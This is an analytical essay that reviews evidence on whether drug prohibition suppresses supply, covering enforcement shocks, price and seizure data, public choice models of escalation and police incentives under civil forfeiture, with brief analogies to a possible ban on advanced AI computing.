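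Much of the disagreement about potency comes from confusing a drug's purity with the strength of the pure drug. Dealers who run short of a drug tend to dilute it. Over a longer period, smugglers under pressure have reason to switch to a drug with more doses per gram. Fentanyl could therefore displace heroin over a decade, yet be sold in weaker form in a year when supply is short. Reuter told Undark that he dislikes the term "iron law" but thinks it describes a general tendency, though too simply. The evidence supports roughly that view.

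### Why governments might escalate

Becker and colleagues model a government that weighs social costs and benefits, but they acknowledge in passing that the real war on drugs may instead reflect "interest group power". Public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to officials and voters, starts from that possibility.

William Niskanen argued in 1971 that the heads of government bureaus try to enlarge their budgets because staff, pay and prestige tend to grow with the budget. A bureau also knows more than the legislature about what its work costs and achieves. A drug enforcement agency can support a request for more money or wider powers by presenting rising seizures as a success or, if drugs remain plentiful, by saying that it lacked the means to stop them.

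Caulkins and Reuter estimate that the United States spent about $40 billion a year on drug control in the late 2000s, roughly three-quarters of it on enforcement. Enforcement cost about $100 per American, too little for most taxpayers to organise against, while many police officers and prison staff depended on that spending for their jobs.

In the opposing model, politicians follow voters, and voters respond to real harm. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if voters' preferences run along a single line, here from lenient to strict, the middle voter's position can defeat any other in a majority vote. That voter wants stricter laws when overdoses or shootings rise and can accept milder ones when they fall.

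A stylised version shows where the models part company. Let *a* and *b* be positive numbers:

- Agency model: change in powers = *a* × leakage
- Voter model: change in powers = *b* × (harm − the harm voters will tolerate)

Powers never shrink in the agency model, because leakage cannot be negative, but in the voter model they shrink once harm falls below the level voters will tolerate. Both models predict new powers while harm is high, so we can distinguish them only by what governments do after harm has fallen.

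The HALT Fentanyl Act shows how hard that test is to apply. The House first passed a version in May 2023, by 289 votes to 133, when overdose deaths were near their peak. Two months earlier, a mother whose son had died of a fentanyl overdose had urged a House subcommittee to act. This looks like politicians responding to voters. The Act became law in 2025, after deaths had dropped sharply, which looks more like the agency model. But deaths in 2024 were only the lowest since 2019, according to Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026), and voters may have found that level intolerable too.

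The agency model does not easily explain the repeals of 1970 and 1974, since drug agents had as much interest in keeping their powers then as later. The repeals do not fit the simplest voter model well either, because the United States was in a heroin epidemic at the time.

Escalation can also happen without self-interested agencies. If demand is inelastic, a crackdown raises dealers' revenue, and dealers may fight over it. Voters who see the violence may demand harsher laws, and honest officials may pass them. If escalation works this way, denying the police any profit from enforcement would not stop it. A ban on advanced computing could avoid this cycle only if evasion produced less visible harm, or if voters blamed enforcement for that harm.

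### How much a ban achieves without escalation

Defenders of prohibition can reply that leakage is a poor measure of failure, because drugs still cost much more than they would in a legal market and fewer people use them as a result. Estimates of the price difference depend heavily on what a legal market would look like. Miron (2003) found in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* that cocaine sold for 262 times the farm price of its coca leaf, but that espresso drinks in Boston sold for 126 to 148 times the farm price of their coffee beans. If a legal drug trade resembled a coffee bar, prohibition would make cocaine about twice as expensive and heroin about six times as expensive. If it resembled the trade in ground coffee, prohibition would make cocaine about 80 times as expensive.

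Miron also compared street prices with those of legally produced cocaine and heroin. After adjusting for the legal suppliers' likely monopoly, he estimated that prohibition made cocaine about four times as expensive and heroin perhaps nineteen times. His estimates are lower than most earlier ones, partly because illegal sellers avoid taxes and regulatory costs, which he thinks make up about half the price of legal goods.

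Most of this price increase seems to come from the ban itself. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure pushes prices up further, though the studies were few and had serious weaknesses. American cocaine prices fell while imprisonment rose, which is why Caulkins and Reuter now consider the risks-and-prices model incomplete. They suggest that the United States could halve the number of its drug prisoners, from 500,000, with only modest effects on drug use. A government that keeps expanding its powers against an established market therefore probably gains little, so critics cannot assume that a ban needs ever-greater powers to work.

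Enforcement may be more effective against new markets than established ones. Kleiman observed that a dealer's risk depends on the amount of enforcement per kilogram sold. If a market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk per kilogram falls by half. Caulkins and Reuter infer that a market can settle at either a small or a large size, and that modest enforcement may be enough to keep a small market small. In many models, the tipping point between the two comes early, at perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the market's eventual size. The idea is hard to test because markets that never grow attract little research.

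Shrinking a mass market is much harder. Caulkins and Reuter's main national example is Communist China's suppression of opium in the 1950s, and they know of no democratic government that has done anything similar. This supports the critics' fear about late bans, but it also gives supporters a reason to ban an activity while it is still rare.

### What decides how a ban fares

Six variables account for most of the differences between bans in these models.

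| Variable | Enforcement is easier when | Example from illegal drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | few people can make the good, and replacements take time | over 2 million people grew or harvested Afghan opium in the mid-2000s |
| Cost lost per seizure | replacing the good costs a large share of its final price | at export, a kilogram of cocaine costs about 2% of its retail price |
| Detectability | making or moving the good is conspicuous | a year's fentanyl for the United States might fit in ten barrels |
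| Elasticity | buyers give up when the price rises | about −0.5, possibly stronger in the long run |
| Substitutes | the alternatives are harmless, or much less useful to buyers | nitazenes are available when fentanyl is not |
| Enforcers' incentives | agencies gain from reducing harm | an agency can ask for more after success or failure |

Illegal drugs themselves vary on these measures. LSD had very few large producers, and its US supply dried up around 2001, after the largest was imprisoned. Caulkins and Reuter find it believable that the arrests caused this, though distributors had also lost the rock concerts where they used to meet.

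The cost of replacement can matter just as much. In the cocaine example, export cost was 2 per cent of the retail price, so doubling the seized share added less than 1 per cent to that price. If replacing the good cost half its final price, the same change would add about 21 per cent. Seizures would then seriously threaten a smuggler's business, even before counting any rise in couriers' pay.

How easily violations can be detected depends partly on how the law is written. Becker and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that a complete ban can be easier to enforce than a tax, because finding the good is usually enough to prove the offence. A compute threshold would not have this advantage, because owning chips would remain legal and inspectors would have to find out how they were being used.

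## Measurements of drug supply and studies of enforcement shocks

Every figure for drug supply is an estimate, because illegal traders don't report their sales. The estimates leave little doubt that large amounts of cocaine are supplied despite the ban, and that the amounts have grown. They are much weaker evidence of what enforcement achieves, because police tend to seize more when supply is larger. To measure the effect of enforcement, researchers need cases where it changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to the drug market, and they have found only a few.

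### Output and users

UNODC estimates cocaine output by measuring the area under coca, largely from satellite images, and multiplying it by the leaf yield per hectare and the amount of cocaine that laboratories can extract from each tonne of leaf. The result is called "potential" manufacture because the method assumes that the whole illegal crop reaches a laboratory. If each of the three figures is 10 per cent too high, the estimate is 33 per cent too high. UNODC (2018) describes the methods in an annex to the *World Drug Report*.

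AsiaOne's *Global trade in cocaine, methamphetamine is booming, UN drug report shows* (2026) reported that, as estimated by this method, the world produced about 4,100 tonnes of pure cocaine in 2024. The estimate for 2023, which ReliefWeb carried, was 3,708 tonnes. Output more than quadrupled between 2014 and 2024, according to UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures*. Chloé Carpentier, who heads UNODC's research section, attributed the growth to more coca planting by farmers and higher productivity when she presented the *World Drug Report 2026* (United Nations transcript, 2026).

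By contrast, UNODC's *Global Opium Cultivation and Production* puts illegal opium output at 2,100 tonnes in 2025, almost 80 per cent below its 2017 peak, mainly because the Taliban banned the crop in Afghanistan.

Estimates of drug use come largely from surveys, which tend to miss people who are homeless, in prison or unwilling to answer. UN News (2026) gives the latest total as 331 million people who used drugs in 2024, including 256 million who used cannabis, 63 million who used opioids and 25 million who used cocaine. The total has grown by 34 per cent in a decade. IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026) treats that growth as part of the evidence that the illegal market is thriving. But the world's population also grew, and UNODC's *List of findings* records a 20 per cent rise in the share of people using drugs. Carpentier added that better data account for some of the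 increase. Drug use probably rose, but by less than 34 per cent.

The supply and user estimates for cocaine are hard to reconcile. According to UNODC's *Global cocaine market*, the amount left for consumption after seizures could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, while the number of users grew much more slowly. UNODC suggests that existing users may be taking far more than they did, or that cocaine may be reaching new users whom the surveys miss. The output figures may also be too high.

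### Prices and purity

If enforcement makes a drug scarce, its price should rise. Street prices can hide the change, however, because a dealer who runs short can dilute the drug and charge the same for it. Analysts therefore adjust for purity and inflation:

real price per pure gram = street price ÷ purity ÷ consumer price index

A buyer who pays $100 for a gram that is half cocaine pays $200 per pure gram. If consumer prices have doubled since the base year, the real price is $100 per pure gram in base-year dollars.

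The correction for purity can be large. The typical retail purity of cocaine, averaged across the governments that report it, rose from 43.5 per cent in 2010 to 59.4 per cent in 2024, according to UNODC's *Cocaine purities*. A dealer who charged the same for a gram throughout would have cut the price of pure cocaine by 27 per cent, and inflation would have cut the real price further.

*The temporal relationship between drug supply indicators* (Werb et al., 2013) compiled the longest government series then available. Between 1990 and 2007, American prices adjusted for inflation and purity fell by 81 per cent for heroin, 80 per cent for cocaine and 86 per cent for cannabis. In Europe, inflation-adjusted prices fell by 74 per cent for opiates and 51 per cent for cocaine. Seizures generally rose over the same period. The paper concluded that expanding efforts to control the market through law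 enforcement were failing.

Their figures support that conclusion for *expanding* enforcement, since drugs became cheaper even as governments spent more on it. But the data all come from years when the ban was in force, so they contain no information about prices without one. Smugglers may also have become more efficient over those years, in which case prices would have fallen even faster with less policing.

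Newer price data are patchy. UNODC's *Drug Trafficking and Cultivation* (2026) reports that the purity-adjusted American series for cocaine and heroin stops after 2018. For later years, UNODC has so little information on American street prices that it often repeats the last known value, which readers could mistake for a stable market. The European series averages prices from 17 countries, weighted by population, and fills gaps with estimates. *Statistical Bulletin 2025* (2025), from the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), warns that the comparability of the price sources "is not always known".

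EUDA's *Cocaine* (2026) reports that the retail price of cocaine in Europe has fallen over the past decade and that its purity in 2024 was 44 per cent above the 2014 level. Even if the street price had not changed, that rise in purity would have made pure cocaine 31 per cent cheaper.

### Why seizures are ambiguous

Governments often announce drug seizures, and the totals are at a record high. The amount seized equals the amount shipped multiplied by the share that police catch, so a record total can reflect better policing, more cocaine being shipped, or both. If traffickers ship four times as much and police catch the same share, both the amount seized and the amount that gets through quadruple.

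Price and purity help show whether seizures rose because of more effective enforcement or greater supply. If police catch a larger share of an unchanged supply, the drug should become more expensive or less pure, whereas growth in supply should make it cheaper or purer. By this test, most of the recent growth in cocaine seizures reflects growth in supply, since purity has risen and UNODC reports falling wholesale prices in several key transit countries.

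Seizures also had a correlation of 0.95 with estimated output between 2005 and 2024, but any two series that rise steadily for twenty years will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other. Three years ago, using figures up to 2021, UNODC found that seizures had grown faster than production and had contained supply to some extent, as ThePrint reported. In the 2026 edition, UNODC says only that seizures have "broadly kept pace".

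Dividing cocaine seizures by output overstates the share intercepted, because output is measured in pure cocaine while police usually weigh whatever is in the package. If police seized 2,000 tonnes in a year when the world produced 4,100, the uncorrected share would be 49 per cent. At the average wholesale purity of 68.9 per cent, those seizures would contain 1,378 tonnes of pure cocaine, or 34 per cent of output. UNODC considers it generally unfeasible to correct national seizure totals accurately for purity, because few governments test enough of what they seize.

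A fall in seizures is just as hard to interpret. Cocaine seizures in Western and Central Europe increased sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026). In 2024 the amount seized in the European Union fell from 419 tonnes to 330, with a 64 per cent fall in Belgium. But the *number* of seizures rose, and France had its largest total ever. EUDA infers that traffickers changed their routes and methods, with more using smaller ports and transfers at sea. GI-TOC's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026), from a research network on organised crime, reaches the same view from wholesale prices and retail availability, though it relies partly on sources in the criminal underworld. Sewage tests provide a check that doesn't depend on police or criminals. Traces of cocaine rose between 2024 and 2025 in 48 of 85 European cities and fell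 in 16.

### Two shortages, in 1995 and 2001

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the chemicals American methamphetamine makers used. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) compared prices, hospital records, treatment admissions and drug tests of people under arrest, mostly in California, before and after the closures.

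The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines dropped by half, and the share of arrested people who tested positive for methamphetamine dropped by 55 per cent. Theft and violent crime hardly changed. The price returned to its old level within four months, as producers found other suppliers. Purity and hospital admissions had nearly recovered within eighteen months.

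This is one of the largest disruptions that researchers have documented in any drug market. The abrupt timing makes a coincidence unlikely, and measures from separate agencies moved together. The episode shows that enforcement can cause a severe shortage, but that the shortage may be brief even after the authorities remove half the supply of an essential ingredient.

Australia's heroin shortage lasted much longer. It began around the start of 2001, when heroin suddenly became scarce, expensive and weak. Opioid deaths among people aged 15 to 54 fell from 938 in 2000 to 386 in 2001, and were still about that low in 2003. Some users turned to other drugs, and cocaine injection rose for a time in Sydney, but no comparable rise in deaths followed.

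The cause of the Australian heroin shortage is less certain than its effects. *Evaluating explanations of the Australian 'heroin shortage'* (Degenhardt et al., 2005) concludes that Australian police probably contributed. A few syndicates imported heroin in large shipments, and police had broken up some of the most important syndicates. But *Changes in Canadian heroin supply coinciding with the Australian heroin shortage* (Wood et al., 2006) reports that heroin use and overdoses also fell in Vancouver at about that time. Australia and Vancouver both got heroin from South-East Asia, so the cause may have been a change there that had little to do with Australian policing. The Australian case is therefore good evidence that a long shortage saves lives, but only moderate evidence that police can produce one.

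### Spraying coca in Colombia

For years Colombian aircraft sprayed coca fields with herbicide. Comparing sprayed areas with unsprayed ones can't show whether this reduced coca growing, because the government sprayed where coca was spreading. *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* (Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo, 2017) instead uses a promise Colombia made in 2006 not to spray within ten kilometres of Ecuador, which had complained that herbicide was drifting across the border. Land just inside that strip should otherwise resemble land just outside it, so a difference in coca between the two shows the effect of spraying.

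Each extra hectare that the aircraft sprayed reduced coca by only 0.022 to 0.03 hectares, so the government had to spray between 33 and 45 hectares to eliminate one hectare of coca. Farmers could replant, move, or save sprayed bushes by pruning them. The estimate applies only to land near one border, but farmers elsewhere had the same options. Colombia suspended aerial spraying in 2015, after the WHO's cancer agency classified the herbicide as a probable carcinogen.

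### Interdiction, crackdowns and violence in Mexico

Colombia had more success targeting cocaine than coca crops. From about 2006 it worked harder to find laboratories and shipments, and less of its cocaine reached the traffickers who carried it through Mexico. In the economic models, such a shortage raises the total value of the remaining cocaine if demand is inelastic, which gives traffickers more to fight over.

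Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020) tested this prediction in *Scarcity without Leviathan*. They compared monthly changes in Colombian cocaine seizures with killings in Mexico, reasoning that the seizures did not depend on events in Mexico. Drug-related violence rose in Mexico when seizures rose in Colombia. The increase was larger near crossings into the United States and in places where several cartels competed, as one would expect if the cartels were fighting over more valuable cocaine. An earlier version of the paper attributed only 10 to 14 per cent of the rise in Mexican violence from 2006 to 2009 to scarcer Colombian cocaine.

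Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015) examined crackdowns inside Mexico. President Felipe Calderón's National Action Party (PAN) led the campaign against the cartels, and its mayors tended to cooperate with his federal forces. Dell compared towns where the PAN narrowly won the mayoralty with towns where it narrowly lost, because these should be much alike, while towns that elect PAN mayors may in general differ from others in many ways. In any given month, the chance of a drug-related killing was about 8 percentage points higher after a PAN mayor took office, a very large effect given that such killings occurred in only about 6 per cent of the months in her sample.

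Most of the dead were themselves involved in the drug trade. Dell attributes the violence to rival gangs moving in to take territory after a crackdown weakened the local gang. She also mapped the cheapest routes to the American border and worked out where traffickers would go if PAN towns became costly to cross. Drug seizures and violence both rose along the predicted detours. This is unusually direct evidence of displacement, because her model identified in advance where the drugs should turn up.

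The two studies support the critics' claim that enforcement can cause bloodshed, which is one step in their second premise. Neither study measured whether legislatures then granted wider powers, so the next step remains an inference.

### The Taliban's poppy ban

The Taliban, whose government few other states recognise, banned poppy in April 2022 and caused the largest supply shock in the history of the drug treaties. Until that year, Afghanistan produced about 80 per cent of the world's illegal opium, according to KabulNow (2026). UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) estimates that the area under poppy shrank from 232,000 hectares in 2022 to 10,200 in 2025. Output fell by 95 per cent in 2023 alone, according to UNODC's *Opium production and prices*, and has stayed low since. The Taliban had imposed a similar ban in 2000, but it lasted only one season before the American invasion.

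A drop of that size in a single year is easy to detect without a sophisticated research design, but its effect on users has been much harder to find. According to UNODC, the share of the world's adults who use opiates fell from 0.61 per cent in 2020 to 0.57 per cent in 2023 and stayed there in 2024. The ban may not have contributed to even that small decline.

The main reason is that traffickers had stockpiled large amounts of opium in anticipation and have been making heroin from it ever since. UNODC expects the stocks in and around Afghanistan to last until the end of 2026. Carpentier said that a major shortage should reach destination markets in 2027. Some signs of a shortage have already appeared, with prices rising in the region and beyond and heroin seizures in 2024 at their lowest since 2002.

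The ban also changed who makes money from opium. A kilogram cost $75 before the ban and $750 in 2024, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan* (2025), and most of the profit went to senior traders and exporters, who had stocks to sell. Farmers had little to sell, and the same Afghan survey found their income from opium at historic lows and described protests and open clashes over the destruction of crops.

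Even a tenfold rise in the price of opium adds little to the street price of heroin in Europe. It takes about ten kilograms of opium to make one kilogram of heroin, so the rise adds $6,750 to the cost of a kilogram of heroin, or less than $7 a gram. The price of opium then fell to $570 a kilogram in 2025, according to figures published on ReliefWeb, although the harvest remained tiny. Traders may have been selling their stocks, or buyers may have been switching to other drugs.

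Other countries have replaced only a small part of the lost crop. Myanmar's output has more than doubled to over 1,000 tonnes, but Afghanistan produced more than 6,000 tonnes in the year before the ban, as Drink and Drugs News' *Global opioid market at a 'turning point', says UNODC* (2026) reports. Myanmar's gain offsets perhaps a tenth of Afghanistan's loss. The price its farmers received rose from about $160 a kilogram in 2019 to $365 in 2025, according to ReliefWeb, which gave them an incentive to grow more. But civil war, poor yields and a shortage of fertiliser held them back, and output grew by only 1 per cent in 2025.

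Synthetic opioids are a more likely replacement for Afghan opium than Burmese poppies. Carpentier reported large increases in seizures of nitazenes, along with hundreds of deaths, in Western and Central Europe, a major market for Afghan heroin. In Afghanistan, more men now seek treatment for problems with pharmaceutical opioids and sedatives than with opiates. UNODC warns that the market could shift permanently to synthetics. If it does, the ban will have suppressed opium but not opioid use, and may have made that use more dangerous.

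### Why American overdose deaths fell

Fatal overdoses from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids in the United States grew more than 25-fold over 15 years, reaching 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024, the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, by a group that includes Caulkins, Humphreys, Pollack and Reuter, offers an explanation. Several of the group have spent years documenting how little ordinary enforcement achieves, so they seem unlikely to credit drug control too readily.

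Traffickers don't publish sales figures and the old price series has lapsed, so the researchers relied on indirect evidence, combining American and Canadian government data with Reddit discussions among drug users about what they can buy. Tests by the Drug Enforcement Administration support their finding that fentanyl weakened. Five in ten of the fake pills the agency analysed in 2024 contained a potentially lethal dose of fentanyl, down from seven in ten in 2023.

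There are other good explanations for the drop in deaths. The Cato Institute gives weight to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, to other harm-reduction services, and to users who have learned to take fewer risks. It calls the fentanyl paper excellent but does not accept that the drop had a single cause. *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, published in Filter, a magazine that favours harm reduction, raises the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. It also points out that deaths from all drugs peaked at 107,941 in 2022, a year before fentanyl deaths peaked.

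If naloxone were responsible for the fall in deaths, people would have kept overdosing at the same rate, but fewer would have died. Emergency visits for opioid overdoses also fell, so naloxone is unlikely to explain the whole decline. If deaths fell because the people at highest risk had already died, the decline should have been gradual and come at different times in different places, depending on when fentanyl arrived. A supply shock explains why pills became weaker, which neither of the other explanations does. It also explains why deaths fell in both the United States and Canada. The two countries have different health systems and drug policies, but their fentanyl is made from many of the same chemicals.

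A supply shock probably explains a substantial part of the decline, but the size of that part is uncertain because all the other causes could have operated at the same time. A shortage of any given size would also save more lives if there were fewer vulnerable users and more naloxone.

The case that China caused the shock is weaker. Driscoll (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, where the study originated, links the decline to restrictions on precursor chemicals, and Axios reads the findings as a victory for diplomatic pressure over street arrests. But the paper describes the disruption only as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". The timing is also a problem, because deaths began to fall in mid-2023, while the American and Chinese presidents did not agree to resume cooperation on drugs until that November, and China did not place three more fentanyl precursors under control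 until September 2024. Chinese officials may have acted quietly earlier. However, a faction of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel reportedly ordered producers to stop making fentanyl in 2023, which could have caused a shortage without any action by China.

Later American measures, such as President Trump's strikes on suspected drug boats, cannot have started the decline in deaths. It began under President Biden and continued under Trump, and the strikes began only in September 2025 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). No one can tell yet whether the shortage will last. Many similar chemicals might replace the precursors, and Carpentier herself wants to see whether the decline continues.

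### Does prohibition suppress supply?

The claim that prohibition fails to suppress supply runs together several different claims, and the evidence is not equally strong for each.

If the claim means that enforcement has not lastingly reduced the worldwide supply of the major drugs, it is right about cocaine. Cocaine output has quadrupled in a decade, and the drug is purer and cheaper. The claim has been wrong about opium for three harvests, although the government that reduced production rules by decree and heroin users have synthetic alternatives. According to IDPC's summary of the *World Drug Report 2026*, opium poppy cultivation has increased, but production in 2025 was still more than 70 per cent below that of 2022.

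The claim is wrong if it means that enforcement never causes real shortages. Methamphetamine users in 1995 and Australian heroin users in 2001 faced drugs that were scarce, weak and expensive, and fewer of them ended up in hospital or died. Even a brief shortage has some value, though it might also lead users to try a more harmful drug.

The claim could also mean that a ban does not reduce the number of people who use drugs. None of the supply series can show whether this is true, because nobody can observe how many people would use cocaine now if it were legal. More than a billion people use tobacco, while 25 million use cocaine. The comparison proves little, since the drugs differ, but it is a reason not to assume that legal cocaine would attract only today's users.

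American alcohol prohibition is a better guide, because alcohol was legal before and after it. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimated drinking from deaths due to cirrhosis and alcoholism, admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. Consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose within several years to between 60 and 70 per cent. These estimates are indirect, but they suggest that the ban reduced drinking even though it was widely evaded.

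The critics' first premise therefore holds in that banned drugs do leak, and cocaine leaks in enormous quantities. But this does not mean that the ban achieves nothing.

### What the successful shocks had in common

The table compares the supply shocks by the point at which supply was vulnerable.

| Shock | Weak point | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US methamphetamine, 1995 | two chemical suppliers | price tripled | about 4 months for price, 18 for purity and hospital admissions |
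| Australian heroin, 2001 | probably a few importing syndicates | opioid deaths fell by 59% in a year | several years |
| Colombian spraying | none, since many small farmers could replant | 0.02 to 0.03 hectares less coca per hectare sprayed | not applicable |
| Afghan poppy, 2022 | one government ruling most of the world's poppy land | output fell by 95% | three harvests so far |
| North American fentanyl, 2023 | possibly a few precursor chemicals | fentanyl deaths fell by over a third | at least to the end of 2024 |

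In each case where supply fell sharply, it seems to have depended on a few firms, smugglers or ingredients, or on land that a single authority controlled. The LSD drought of 2001 fits this pattern, as it followed the imprisonment of the largest American producer. Spraying targeted the stage of the trade with the most participants and the cheapest product, and achieved almost nothing.

Cunningham and Liu (2003), in *Impacts of federal ephedrine and pseudoephedrine regulations on methamphetamine-related hospital admissions*, examined four American rules on chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Hospital admissions fell after the rules of 1989, 1995 and 1997, which restricted chemicals used by large laboratories. The 1996 rule, aimed at small producers, had little effect. The drug, the users and the enforcing agency were the same throughout, so the number of producers each rule targeted could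 plausibly explain the difference.

Enforcement can cause a supply shock when there are few suppliers, but how long the shock lasts depends on how quickly others can replace them. American methamphetamine makers only had to find another seller of a common medicinal chemical. Australian importers had to rebuild connections abroad and ship heroin across an ocean to a small market. Afghan farmers could sow poppy again next autumn, and only the Taliban's willingness to use force stops them.

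These findings come from a small and selective set of cases. Researchers tend to study dramatic shortages and rarely study the thousands of arrests and seizures that did not change prices. Police may often have targeted markets with few suppliers and had no effect, so the cases are better evidence of where enforcement can work than of how often it does.

The Taliban ended nearly all opium production in Afghanistan, yet traffickers could go on supplying heroin for years from their stocks. If governments stopped the manufacture of AI chips, the chips already in private hands would be a similar stock. Unlike opium, which is used up when someone takes it, a chip can run for years, so the same chips could support one forbidden training run after another until they failed or became too outdated to be useful.

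## Studies of police incentives: forfeiture and military equipment

Police powers over drugs may have grown because drugs kept getting past existing controls, or because police forces gained from having the powers. Civil forfeiture is the best place to look for such a gain. It lets the government take property by suing the property itself, without convicting its owner, and in most American states the police keep much of what they take. The rules on who gets the money vary between states and over time, so researchers can compare how police behave when they keep the proceeds and when they don't. Researchers have also studied a programme, begun by Congress as a drug measure, that gives police surplus military equipment.

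### How a civil forfeiture works

Suppose an officer stops a driver, finds $5,000 in cash and suspects it came from selling drugs. In most places the officer can seize the money without arresting the driver. The seizure requires probable cause, which means a reasonable basis for believing the money is linked to crime.

If the case goes through the federal system, the agency normally has 60 days to send the owner a notice, or 90 if local police made the seizure. The owner then has at least 35 days to file a claim. If nobody files one, the agency can declare the money forfeit without going to a judge, and most federal civil forfeitures end this way. If the owner files a claim, prosecutors generally have 90 days to go to court or return the money.

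In a civil forfeiture case, the defendant is the property, as in *U.S. v. One 2003 Mercedes Benz CL500*, an example from *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019). *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2017) traces the practice to English maritime law, which let the Crown take a ship whose owner was abroad or hard to find.

In federal court, prosecutors must prove the property's link to crime by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the link is more likely than not. *Civil asset forfeiture, equitable sharing, and policing for profit* (Holcomb, Kovandzic and Williams, 2011) reports that state standards range from probable cause to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Where the standard is lower than in a criminal trial, a driver acquitted of drug dealing can still lose the seized cash. Owners can argue that they didn't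 know about the crime, but in most states they have to prove it.

Many owners have little financial reason to contest a forfeiture. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, put the median forfeiture across 21 states at $1,276 in the 2020 edition of its report *Policing for Profit*. It estimated that a lawyer would charge at least $3,000 for a simple case. After paying the lawyer, even an owner who was certain to win would end up about $1,700 worse off than one who gave up.

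State law determines who gets the proceeds of a state forfeiture. Maine puts them in its general fund and Missouri gives them to schools, but most states let the police keep more than half. Local police also have a federal option called equitable sharing. They can work with a federal agency on a case, or seize property themselves and ask a federal agency to "adopt" it. The federal government then gives them up to 80 per cent of the proceeds. Missouri police could get $4,000 of the driver's $5,000 this way, although they would get nothing under state law.

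### The laws of 1984 and 2000

From 1970, federal agents could seize property used in drug crimes, and from 1978 they could also seize the proceeds, but the money went to the Treasury. The Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984 put the money into a fund for law enforcement and created equitable sharing, which initially gave local police up to 90 per cent of the proceeds. The median state had let them keep nothing. Kantor and colleagues report that federal forfeitures rose from $27 million in 1984 to $556 million in 1993.

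Officials were open about the purpose. Richard Thornburgh, a former attorney general, spoke with satisfaction of a dealer serving time in "a forfeiture-financed prison" after agents in a "forfeiture-provided automobile" had arrested him.

Reports of abuse led Congress to pass the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act in 2000. Until then, the government had needed to show only probable cause, and the owner then had to show that the property was not connected to a crime. The Act moved the burden of proof to the government and raised the standard to a preponderance of the evidence. It also set the deadlines described above, abolished the bond that owners had to post before contesting a seizure, and created a uniform defence for innocent owners. But police could still keep the money, and the Act extended forfeiture of criminal proceeds, a power that began with drugs, to many kinds of fraud and other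 crime.

Holcomb and colleagues recount that lobbying by police organisations weakened the reform bill and added provisions that strengthened forfeiture in some circumstances. Congress had earlier adopted amendments requiring police to divide federal payments according to their own state's law, but repealed them before they took effect. That history fits the agency model, in which officials defend whatever enlarges their budgets. It doesn't show that lobbying was decisive, since many legislators also thought that forfeiture worked.

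### How counties took the money back

A police force that seizes more may get a smaller budget. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson 2004), a working paper that became a journal article in 2007, compared police seizures with county budgets in 48 states during the 1990s. It examined how each county's budget changed after years of larger and smaller seizures, which rules out explanations based on permanent differences between counties.

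For every extra dollar per resident that police seized through the federal programme, counties cut their police allocation by about $1.55 the following year. Allowing for separate trends in each state reduced the estimate to 95 cents, which was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. Counties therefore seem to have taken back roughly all the money. They took back less of what police seized under state law, perhaps 25 to 40 cents in the dollar, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Much of the money went to courts and jails.

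Causation could also run the other way, if police who expect a budget cut seize more to make up for it. Baicker and Jacobson tested this using mayoral elections, because cities spend more on police in election years whether or not crime has risen. Each extra dollar of police budget reduced seizures by only about 6 cents, so this response can explain little of the link between seizures and budgets.

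They then asked whether police seize more where they can keep more. For each additional ten percentage points that state law gave police, seizures were about 19 cents higher per resident, and a further 9 cents higher in states where counties took back relatively little. These differences are large, since the average was only $1.14 per resident. Drug arrests were higher only where police kept the money in practice, by about 17 per 100,000 people for each ten points, or 4 per cent of the average.

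Police in those states also arrested more people for possession relative to sales. Baicker and Jacobson connect this with a story from the 1980s in which New York police received orders to put roadblocks on the southbound side of a motorway, where drug buyers carried cash, instead of the northbound side, where the police might have found drugs.

The evidence on county budgets is stronger than the evidence on police. State sharing rules did not change during the study period, so the analysis of police behaviour had to compare different states. States that let police keep more of what they seize may also have more drug trafficking, or voters who want more drug arrests. Still, arrests followed the money police actually kept rather than the share set by statute, which suggests that police responded to the incentive.

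### Avoiding strict state laws

If police respond to money, those in states with strict forfeiture laws should use the federal programme more. Holcomb and colleagues tested this on 563 police and sheriffs' departments with more than 100 officers, using average federal payments from 2000 to 2004. They scored each state on the share of proceeds that police could keep, the standard of proof, and whether the owner or the government had the burden of proof in innocent-owner cases.

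Departments received more federal money where state law made forfeiture harder or less rewarding, even after the researchers controlled for violent crime, drug arrests and region. The share of forfeiture proceeds that police could keep had a small effect. A share 25 percentage points higher was associated with about 2 cents less per resident in federal payments, a result significant only at the 10 per cent level. The results for standards of proof and rules on innocent owners were firmer.

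The Institute for Justice paid for part of this research, though the researchers say it had no role in the design or conclusions. Holcomb, Williams and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in *Civil Asset Forfeiture Laws and Equitable Sharing Activity by the Police*, a larger study of nearly 600 agencies from 2000 to 2012.

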